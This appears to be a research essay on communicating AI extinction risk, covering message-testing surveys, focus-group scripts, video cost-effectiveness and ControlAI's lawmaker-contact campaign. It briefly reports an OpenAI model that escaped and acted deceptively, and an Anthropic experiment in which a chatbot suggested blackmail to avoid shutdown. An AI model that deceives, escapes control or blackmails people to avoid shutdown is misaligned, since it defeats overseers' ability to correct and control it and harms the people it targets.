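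The self-reference argument has better support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after an imagined event. In an experiment with 894 people, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily life, another read an expert's account of such an attack, and a third wrote about something unrelated. Those who wrote about themselves felt 0.38 standard deviations closer to the risk than those who read the expert's account, and their support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher. A shift of 0.54 would raise support from 50% to about 71%.

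Another of their experiments, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. Writing a story made that risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised support for funding by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with reading one. A message can make a remote danger feel personal, but that doesn't always change what people want done about it. Short videos may also have less effect, because participants spent about six minutes writing, and a clip that everyone sees can't mention each viewer's job and family.

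Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked in May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but stayed low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. This fits the idea that people respond to harms they can picture, but it may mostly reflect what was in the news. The search data also end a year before the warnings of September 2026. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but according to YouGov's 2026 figures, it has grown among liberals.

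### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would move people to act. They tested 18 written messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

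Messages about jobs ranked first and those about existential risk last. Messages about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, who are among the easiest to reach on TikTok.

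Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), so the overall ranking is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. It could still depend on which messages represented each theme. One mental health message, about an AI that was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the average for its theme. Respondents chose the other two mental health messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, a single good or bad message about extinction could have made a similar difference.

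The format also requires people to mark one message as the least likely to make them act, even if all of them would. Suppose Carol, the invented bus driver, sees four messages and would sign a petition after reading any of them. If she always marks the one about extinction, that theme will come last in her results, although she would have signed after reading it.

The gap looks smaller when people rate each worry separately. In a Rethink Priorities survey, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Americans rated how much they agreed with several positions, on a scale from −3 to 3. Concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy averaged 1.4, and "AI poses significant danger" averaged 1.2. But respondents also tended to agree, with an average of 1.0, that such ethical problems should be put ahead of more speculative harms.

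About as many people worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs, but messages about existential risk do worse than messages about jobs when the two compete. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. They also note that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI.

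Messages about everyday harms have the advantage that people already expect those harms. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, the report on the five-country survey, found that people think AI will make almost everything they care about worse. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), a survey of 2,013 Swedes that the foundation helped to run in March, found even more pessimism in Sweden. The share of Swedes who expected AI to worsen unemployment was about 30 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to help, among both men and women. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected an improvement.

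But worrying about jobs doesn't necessarily lead to political action. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A clip about jobs might therefore prompt viewers to retrain rather than protest.

A campaign on short-video apps could also miss some of the people most willing to act. The Seismic Foundation used its survey to identify groups that are concerned about AI and unusually active in politics. One of them, the "World Guardians", includes an estimated 31 million people across the five countries. They vote, sign petitions and worry about AI's effect on society, but they are slightly older than average and prefer to get their news from television.

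Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. For example, a campaign about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protections, which would also help against more dangerous systems. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

### The case for saying it plainly

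Nate Soares argues for the opposite approach in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He says listeners notice how a speaker feels, so someone who seems embarrassed to mention extinction makes it easy to dismiss. He advises treating the danger as a serious and widely held concern, and pointing out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it.

Soares also thinks that watered-down warnings sound dishonest. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. One of its drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too mild. He argued that people who really believed everyone might die would ask for much more than an annual report, so politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate the technology industry. He accepts that the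 bill's failure fits both explanations.

Avoiding the subject can also keep it obscure, because if everyone who fears extinction talks about smaller risks, each of them may think nobody else is worried. Soares describes a dinner where guests were encouraged to speak their minds to an elected official, but said only that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. Members of Congress had also praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book in private, but none would endorse it in public.

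The evidence for all this is anecdotes and endorsements. Of seven national security professionals Soares and Yudkowsky approached about the book, five praised it strongly, one gave it qualified support and one didn't have time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and few celebrities replied to cold emails. Praise from people who agreed to read a book is also weak evidence of how Carol would react to a one-minute clip.

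Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of success. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people act, while Soares wants people to understand that the danger is extinction. Someone who joins a campaign because of a clip about jobs might leave once the government pays for retraining. The clip would have mobilised that person without helping to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

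### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this objection with 10,800 participants from Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

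Each participant saw five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. Each headline came with a few introductory lines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk.

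| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step on the five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. After they corrected for testing so many, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant.

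The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The two results average to a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, so the headlines may have distracted participants slightly, but a large effect is unlikely. In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction.

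Both sides of the dispute can use these results. In announcing them, Hoes wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that takes existential risk seriously, objected to that phrase but welcomed the finding as proof that the distraction claim is false.

The experiments show that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals much less worried about immediate harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions might still be distracted. A person can worry about scams and superintelligence at the same time, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and devotes three to superintelligence has only seven left for everything else. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that debates driven by extreme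 positions on AI undermine effective governance. Testing whether institutions are distracted would require tracking budgets, hearings and regulators' time, which a survey experiment can't do.

The results don't answer Trippenbach and colleagues either, because people can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still do nothing about it.

Reading about catastrophe may make people more negative about AI in general. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't, though the analysis had no comparison group. Participants also became less confident in safety testing, but Hou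 and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which could explain the change. The result for participants' views on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

In the main part of the same study, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI. It made little difference whether the articles described AI in human terms, such as "think", or in more technical ones. A clip's message may therefore matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

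### Starting with current problems

Engagious tried to combine the two approaches in dial tests it ran in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them and which put them off. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women were tested in separate groups.

The script that worked best began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising. It then told the story of the escaped OpenAI model, which had also acted deceptively. Only then it turned to future catastrophes, such as people using AI to cause mass harm or seize power, and AI threatening humanity on its own. It ended with rules the government could introduce, including safety tests and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

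Before the tests began, Engagious had planned to discuss current problems first and then catastrophe, and it doesn't report trying the reverse order. The tests therefore show that this order can work, but not that it works better than starting with extinction.

The story of the escaped model made catastrophe seem more plausible to conservatives, which warnings from AI leaders had failed to do. Most participants hadn't known about the incident, and many were horrified. This weakens the case for Soares's recommendation to cite the heads of AI companies. It also challenges Trippenbach and colleagues, because catastrophe seemed less abstract once people heard about a real incident.

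Trippenbach and colleagues' own argument helps to explain this. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though its subject was extinction-level destruction. They think it worked because many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The incidents of summer 2026 may have given people a similar, though much weaker, reference point for AI. If so, messages about existential risk might do better now than they did in October 2025.

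Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films about AI make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. But when Engagious's second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious thinks this gave them something familiar to compare the danger with.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for safety tests may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. A campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence probably would need to, since few people would want such a ban just to protect their privacy.

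Engagious found that conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the rules too, but some doubted that companies would obey them.

Engagious's summary omits who commissioned the tests, the number of participants and their dial scores. Even with those figures, focus groups couldn't show what share of the country would react the same way. A group of ten people chosen at random would have a margin of error of 31 points, and recruiters don't choose at random. Participants also hear one another's opinions, so one confident speaker can sway the rest. Focus groups are better for finding out why a line fails. For example, "AI is making people dumber" failed because people who used AI didn't think it was making them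 dumber.

The full script would be hard to fit into a one-minute clip, which has room for about 150 words, or fewer than 40 for each of the four stages. Campaigners could spread the stages over several clips, but a feed's algorithm might show viewers the clip about catastrophe first, or show them only that one.

### Approval without action

None of these studies reports whether a message about AI made anyone act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them act, which people often misjudge. Hoes and Gilardi included questions about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article reports only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits. In Wilson's pilot study, 56% of those who read the article on superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation, but that figure has the same weakness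 as the finding that 52% said they were more concerned.

A direct test would randomly assign people to watch a clip about jobs or a clip about extinction, then offer everyone the same real petition for mandatory safety testing of advanced AI. If 5% signed after the jobs clip and 3% after the extinction clip, about 1,500 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A second petition, for a ban on superintelligence, would show whether people who signed because of jobs would also support the measure Soares cares about most.

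## Audience and cost of AI risk videos

Nobody seems to have tested whether a clip about superintelligence gets people to sign a petition, but the makers of such videos know how many views they got and how much they spent. The makers of two projects from the summer of 2025, a half-hour YouTube video and a stream of short TikTok clips, published unusually detailed figures, but they didn't measure what viewers believed before or after watching.

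### A half-hour video

The long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. It retells AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In a retrospective on its videos, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that by December 2025 this one had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch hours, and had cost about $160,000. That works out as follows:

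1,400,000 × 60 / 8,900,000 ≈ 9.4 minutes per view

$160,000 / 1,400,000 ≈ $0.11 per hour watched

The average view covered 29% of the video, which implies a length of about 32.5 minutes. This average doesn't show how many viewings reached the ending, which the team considers one of the video's emotional strengths. The number could be zero, if everyone left after nine minutes, or about 2.6 million, if 29 viewers in 100 stayed to the end and the rest left at once.

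About $50,000 of the cost was direct spending, and the rest is the estimated value of roughly 450 hours of staff time. The total doesn't seem to include the cost of the organisation's newsletter, which promoted the video to 500,000 people. A group without a similar mailing list would have to find its first viewers another way.

The subject also helped. 80,000 Hours notes that AI 2027 "seems to do well by default", since a BBC World Service video about it was an outlier success too. The team's second video, about the Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" incident, cost slightly more, at $174,000, but had only 2.7 million views by December. Each hour watched cost $0.39, which is still cheap, but the result suggests that a funder shouldn't expect every $160,000 video to do as well as the one about AI 2027.

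Both videos have kept gaining views. When it released its third video in 2026, 80,000 Hours said the first had passed 10 million views. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) puts the second at over 3 million. If people still watch the first for 9.4 minutes on average, its cost per hour of viewing has fallen to about $0.10.

The team is less sure what those hours achieved. It says it doesn't have "good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". When a commenter asked what the programme was trying to achieve, the team replied that it hadn't yet settled on a final measure of success. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention. The equivalent of one reading hour would then cost between $0.34 and $34. The team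 considers even the higher figure acceptable compared with its other programmes.

A viewer could also finish the video without having heard the argument for superintelligence risk. One critic complained that it told a story instead of making an argument. The team later said that its first two videos had addressed its central message only indirectly, so it based the third on Yudkowsky and Soares's book and tried to present a complete argument.

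### A stream of clips

Michaël Trazzi, who had directed a documentary about the California bill SB 1047, began posting roughly one TikTok clip a day in June 2025. Most of his popular clips were excerpts from other people's interviews with figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. In August he applied through Manifund for a grant of $2,000 a week. He first asked for $40,000, enough for 20 weeks, and later lowered the goal to $29,700.

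In the first four weeks of the grant, his clips got 5.0 million views on TikTok and YouTube. They cost $8,000, or $1.60 per thousand views. His best-case forecast was about $4, and he estimated that TikTok advertising cost $5 to $15. The AI 2027 video cost about $18 per thousand views, or 11 times as much as the clips.

One clip, in which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid automation and self-improving AI, had 1.2 million views within two weeks, almost a quarter of the four-week total. A clip of Yudkowsky saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence had 68,000. Trazzi reasonably argues that funders have to pay for many clips that get few views to get a few popular ones, but this dependence on a few clips makes any four-week average unreliable.

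Not all of the views were of warnings about AI risk. Trazzi mixes them with general clips about AI, hoping that people who watch the general clips will see the warnings later. One of his most popular clips before the grant, with about 600,000 views, showed Altman explaining that a court could obtain people's ChatGPT logs. A donor pointed out that some of the most watched clips barely touched on AI safety. A thousand views of actual warnings must therefore have cost more than $1.60.

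### Counting minutes instead of views

A view on TikTok can last half a second, so counting views flatters short clips. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), compared channels by viewer-minutes instead. A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. They then adjusted the minutes for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

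Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion. Qf is fidelity, which covers how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. It is 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

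The best results came from two channels that earn money from their content, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Long podcasts and short-form videos did worse. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10.

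Trazzi's TikTok channel originally scored 18. In a comment on the forum version of the analysis, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), he said the correct figure was 389. The analysis had put his costs at $24,000, while he counted only the $8,000 for his four weeks on the grant. The lower cost triples the score, so the corrected watch time must account for the remaining factor of about seven.

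Trazzi called both numbers quality-adjusted, but they look like unadjusted minutes. At a cost of $8,000, a score of 389 minutes per dollar means 3.1 million minutes, which is plausible for his channel. If those minutes were already adjusted by the weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch had given him, the channel would have needed 31 million actual minutes. In a later comment, Trazzi treated the 18 as unadjusted and replaced it with 160.

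The figure of 160 minutes per dollar is 4.15 million minutes of watch time divided by $26,000. That cost counts all 13 weeks since the first clip, including the unpaid ones, because Abramovitch insisted on it. This seems fair, since the watch time covers the same weeks. The figure allows a comparison with the long video. The number of TikTok views is an estimate based on a commenter's figure of 217 views per dollar, which used the original cost of $24,000.

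| | AI 2027 video | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July to December 2025 | 15 June to 10 September 2025 |
| Cost | $160,000 | $26,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | about 5.2 million |
| Cost per thousand views | $18 | $5 |
| Watch time per view | 9.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 160 |

The clips were cheaper per view and the long video was cheaper per minute. But the 13 weeks include a slow start. If views in the four funded weeks also lasted 0.8 minutes on average, those weeks produced about 500 minutes per dollar, almost as many as the long video. (Chen and Abramovitch put the long video's cost at only $126,000, which would raise its figure to about 670.)

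### How much the weights matter

The next table applies the whole formula to the AI 2027 video and to an invented clip with the same watch time per view and cost per minute as Trazzi's. Asterisks mark assumptions. The video's fidelity score is the one Abramovitch gave the channel, according to Trazzi. The clip's weights are the ones Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok channel.

| | AI 2027 video | Invented clip |
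|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 40,000* |
| Length | 32.5 minutes | 2 minutes* |
| Share watched | 29% | 40%* |
| Viewer-minutes | 84 million | 32,000 |
| Audience (Qa) | 4* | 2 |
| Fidelity (Qf) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Alignment (Qm) | 0.5* | 0.5 |
| Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes | 84 million | 3,200 |
| Cost | $160,000 | $200* |
| Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 16 |

The long video scores 33 times higher than the clip. Trazzi proposed different weights for his clips: 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment. These multiply to about 1.0 instead of 0.1, which raises the clip's score from 16 to 162 and cuts the long video's lead to about three times, with no change in minutes watched or money spent.

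Trazzi had reasons for his numbers. Most of his watch time came from clips longer than a minute, which is enough time to make a point, and many of his viewers lived in rich countries. But he had first set fidelity at 0.9, and halved it after another commenter objected and he compared it with the scores of other channels. That change halved his result, which is therefore too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

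Miles's weight shows how much a weight can depend on who the evaluator asks. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of him. Miles got a total weight of 12, so one minute of his videos counted as much as 120 minutes of Trazzi's clips. Abramovitch concedes that the sample leaned towards people in AI safety. Asking them is a sensible way to find out who recruits researchers, but we can learn very little from their answers about who could reach Carol, the invented bus driver.

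Even the supposedly objective inputs were unreliable. The analysis estimated that Miles's videos had cost $1 million, including the value of unpaid work, but Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He also said that it had undercounted his own channel and left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. By his estimate, the errors had made him look less than a twelfth as cost-effective as he was.

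One evaluator, Abramovitch, had also questioned Trazzi's grant on Manifund, asking whether reposting clips justified a salary of $100,000 a year. The other, Chen, had given the project a small amount of money. Abramovitch says they planned the analysis before Trazzi applied and that he tried to treat every channel alike. He published the spreadsheet so that others could enter their own weights, which is probably the most useful part of the analysis.

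### Is the tenth minute worth as much as the first?

Under the formula, ten people who each watch for one minute count the same as one person who watches for ten. Several commenters doubted this, because a viewer probably learns more from the first minute on a new subject than from the hundredth. One of them ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips moved from near the bottom to first place with 217, and the AI 2027 video's channel came second with 36.

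Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth less but thought the difference was small. He asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less.

A compromise is to let the value of a view grow with the logarithm of the minutes watched, as another comment suggested. With ln(1 + minutes), a view of 9.4 minutes is worth 2.34 and a view of 0.8 minutes is worth 0.59, so the long view is worth 4 times as much instead of 12. The results per dollar are then:

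AI 2027 video: 8,900,000 × 2.34 / 160,000 ≈ 130

TikTok clips: 5,200,000 × 0.59 / 26,000 ≈ 118

That is practically a tie. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it uses average watch times when it should use each person's own. But it shows that the choice of curve can determine which comes out ahead, even before any judgment about audience or fidelity.

The Existential Risk Observatory instead estimates how many minds it has changed. Its founder commented that its work, mostly in traditional media, had persuaded about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. This assumes that 22% of the people it reached changed their minds and didn't change back. An accurate figure of this kind would be more useful than minutes watched, but the 22% comes from the Observatory's own surveys, and the two surveys described earlier had no control group. The founder also said that its estimate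 of how many people it reached might be too high.

### Who watches clips, and what they do next

The argument for short clips is that they can reach people like Carol, who wouldn't click on a half-hour video about superintelligence after a day of driving but might watch Schmidt for 40 seconds if he appeared between two recipes. If she keeps watching, TikTok may show her more clips on the subject. Trazzi expects most of the benefit to come from this repeated exposure, because he thinks people who end up working on AI safety usually encountered the idea several times first. Another commenter argued that many regular podcast listeners are already convinced or just enjoy the show.

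Trazzi said in his application that he wanted to reach younger people who get their information from TikTok, but 88% of his audience was over 25 and 61% was over 35. An older audience may help a campaign that wants voters, though it weakens the claim that the clips reach future researchers at university.

Drew Spartz, who makes long videos for AI Species, decided against making short ones. (One of his videos got 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*.) In comments on the analysis, he wrote that short-form creators "famously have very little ability to influence their audience" and struggle to get viewers to buy a product or join an online group, let alone a protest. As evidence, he said a short-form view earns 10 to 100 times less from advertising and sponsorship than a long-form view.

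Most of that gap may reflect viewing time, since a view of the AI 2027 video lasted about 12 times as long as a view of one of Trazzi's clips. At that ratio, advertisers would pay between an eighth as much and the same amount for a minute of short-form attention as for a minute of long-form attention. That supports some discount for clips, but perhaps a much smaller one than Abramovitch's. However, advertisers pay for sales, which may be a poor guide to whether a viewer comes to believe something new.

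Few of Trazzi's viewers finished his most popular clip or followed him after seeing it. TikTok reported that 15.5% of viewers watched it to the end, though its retention graph put the figure nearer 10%. The clip had 1.4 million views and, by his estimate, brought in 11,000 followers, or 0.8% of views. Across his early clips, about 0.5% of viewers opened his profile, which at first had no link. He also didn't ask viewers to do anything in the clips, because he thought TikTok would show them to fewer people if he did. These figures therefore don't show how viewers would have responded to a request.

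The experiment by Chmel and colleagues partly supports both sides, since following creators changed people's views but didn't make them more likely to vote or protest. But Trazzi's viewers, unlike many of the experiment's participants, aren't paid to watch.

Funders are already acting on estimates like these. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to justify a three-month fellowship for 20 new video creators. That may be a fair average for existing channels, but newcomers have no audience yet, and many will never find one. Results for the established channels in the views-per-dollar ranking ranged from 1 to 217.

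## From watching a video to writing to a lawmaker

Watch time doesn't show whether anyone acted on a video. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, counts messages to lawmakers, which are closer to action. It works with video creators to warn people about extinction, and its website helps them write to their lawmakers. For December 2024 to January 2026, ControlAI (2026) reports 14 videos made with creators, over 30,000 people in the United States and Britain who contacted lawmakers, and over 160,000 messages.

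Sending a message is better evidence of willingness to act than telling a pollster you would. But the figures don't show how many of the 30,000 people had seen one of the videos. They are also weak evidence about one-minute clips, because partners such as the science channel SciShow and the animation channel Rational Animations mainly make long-form videos.

### How the campaign works

ControlAI needs other people's channels because few people watch its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on its YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

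Viewers can contact lawmakers through an online tool. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers three steps for emailing, writing to or calling a representative, and says they take one to three minutes. According to ControlAI's *Take Action*, the tool writes a message and sends it to an American user's senators. For British users, it writes an email asking their MP to sign ControlAI's campaign statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

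Suppose Carol, the invented bus driver, watches the SciShow episode and uses the tool. Ohio has two senators, so in two minutes she could add one person and two messages to ControlAI's totals. If she uses the tool again when a newsletter arrives in the spring, she will have sent four messages, but she might still rank AI ninth among the issues that affect her vote.

### What the totals can show

The average person sent about five messages:

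160,000 / 30,000 ≈ 5.3

If most of these went to pairs of senators, the average person used the tool two or three times.

Later in 2026, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, put the total at over 200,000 messages, still from "over 30k people". (A ControlAI page about its American work gives over 195,000, perhaps because it leaves out Britain.) The new messages may have come mostly from people who had written before, but at the earlier average of 5.3 messages per person, 200,000 messages would mean about 37,500 people, which is also "over 30k".

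Miotti and his co-authors, who all work on the campaign, give these figures for its reach:

| Level of involvement | Number |
|---|---|
| Times an ad or post appeared on someone's screen | about 200 million |
| Subscribers to the mailing list | 180,000 |
| People who contacted a lawmaker | over 30,000 |
| Supporters willing to spend five minutes a week on small tasks | about 2,000 |
| People who came to trial events in person | dozens |

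Participation falls quickly as the effort required grows. At most about one subscriber in six has ever written to a lawmaker through the tool, and about one in 90 has agreed to give five minutes a week.

These figures give only a rough upper limit on the conversion rate, the share of a video's viewers who go on to write to a lawmaker. If all 30,000 people had come from the two videos with known audiences, they would equal 0.9% of those videos' 3.4 million views. The real rate must be lower, probably much lower, because the other 12 videos, the advertisements and the mailing list brought in some of those people.

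The mailing list alone could account for most of the messages. Miotti and colleagues say that about 2% of subscribers act when ControlAI emails them a request. With 180,000 subscribers, that is 3,600 people, or 7,200 messages if each person writes to two senators. Twenty-two emails would produce nearly 160,000 messages without anyone watching another video. The list was presumably smaller for much of 2025, so reaching that total would have taken more emails. But some subscribers probably joined because of a video, and if so, the video contributed to every message they sent later.

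Even an exact conversion rate wouldn't show that a video had made anyone more willing to act. Some viewers were probably worried already and only needed a convenient way to complain.

### Did the messages win over lawmakers?

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's home page, says over 125 British lawmakers support its statement "in part" because they received thousands of messages from the public. An assessment of the British campaign by lgonza and a co-author suggests that the messages played a small part. They estimate that British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which directly won about 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters ControlAI had by 5 May 2026, or one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

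Most of the remaining supporters came from briefings. ControlAI's staff held over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after being briefed. If every meeting was with a different undecided politician, briefings produced about 78 supporters (160 × 0.485). That leaves around 40 who signed for other reasons, such as an email from ControlAI's staff.

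The assessment isn't independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and much of their information came from ControlAI. They disclose these ties, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. But the ties would more likely lead them to overstate the emails' effect than to understate it, so the low figure is fairly believable.

lgonza's estimate may still miss indirect effects. An MP who has received 30 emails about superintelligence might be quicker to accept a briefing, and if the MP then became a supporter, the estimate would count that as a result of the briefing. Mass letter-writing has also worked on a larger scale. In the Friends of the Earth campaign for a British climate law, launched in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the law in 2008. But that campaign also had a coalition of more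 than 100 organisations, and most people already accepted that climate change was real.

Support from lawmakers also doesn't guarantee influence over policy. Most of ControlAI's British supporters are backbenchers and peers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between government ministers and AI companies or their allies over about 15 months, compared with roughly one for ControlAI. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May.

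Most of the messages went to American lawmakers, and their effect is harder to judge. ControlAI gives the number of supporters it has won in Britain and Canada, but for the United States it mainly reports briefings, over 100 of them with members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

### Recruiting the messengers

ControlAI is one of several groups that recruit people who already know how to keep an audience's attention. The Frame Fellowship, which ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026, gave creators funding, studio space and mentors. In return, 60% of what they posted during the eight-week program had to be about AI's effects on society. Frame reports that 11 fellows made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece.

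Some of those views went to videos about subjects other than extinction. Fellows could meet the quota with videos about automation at work, and up to 40% of their posts could be about anything. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She thinks her viewers might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

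The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2025 survey on superhuman AI, also pays for videos. According to the Inquirer, its media fund had supported 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. AI safety groups have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

A bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us came closest to a test of short-form video. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in Berkeley in July 2026, with some of the funding from MIRI. They had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. If all of them had lasted the month, they would have posted over 1,800 clips.

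The organisers wanted participants to build audiences that trusted them, so they told participants they didn't have to mention AI. Many made videos about other things. The most viewed clip in the bootcamp's own feed was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. One of the most successful clips about AI, with over 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, so it probably made viewers less worried about AI. But Avalon Warren, a fashion creator with 1.3 million followers, made a video about an OpenAI security incident, a topic her followers wouldn't search for.

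One organiser hoped the bootcamp would get more views per dollar than advertising, but views alone wouldn't show whether anyone had written to a lawmaker.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, who makes the AI Species videos, told an audience of creators how he revived a video that had drawn few viewers. It was about an experiment by Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's research paper. The video then got 10 million views.

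This wasn't a controlled test, and the video might have become popular anyway. But Spartz's explanation is plausible, and other creators will probably copy the method.

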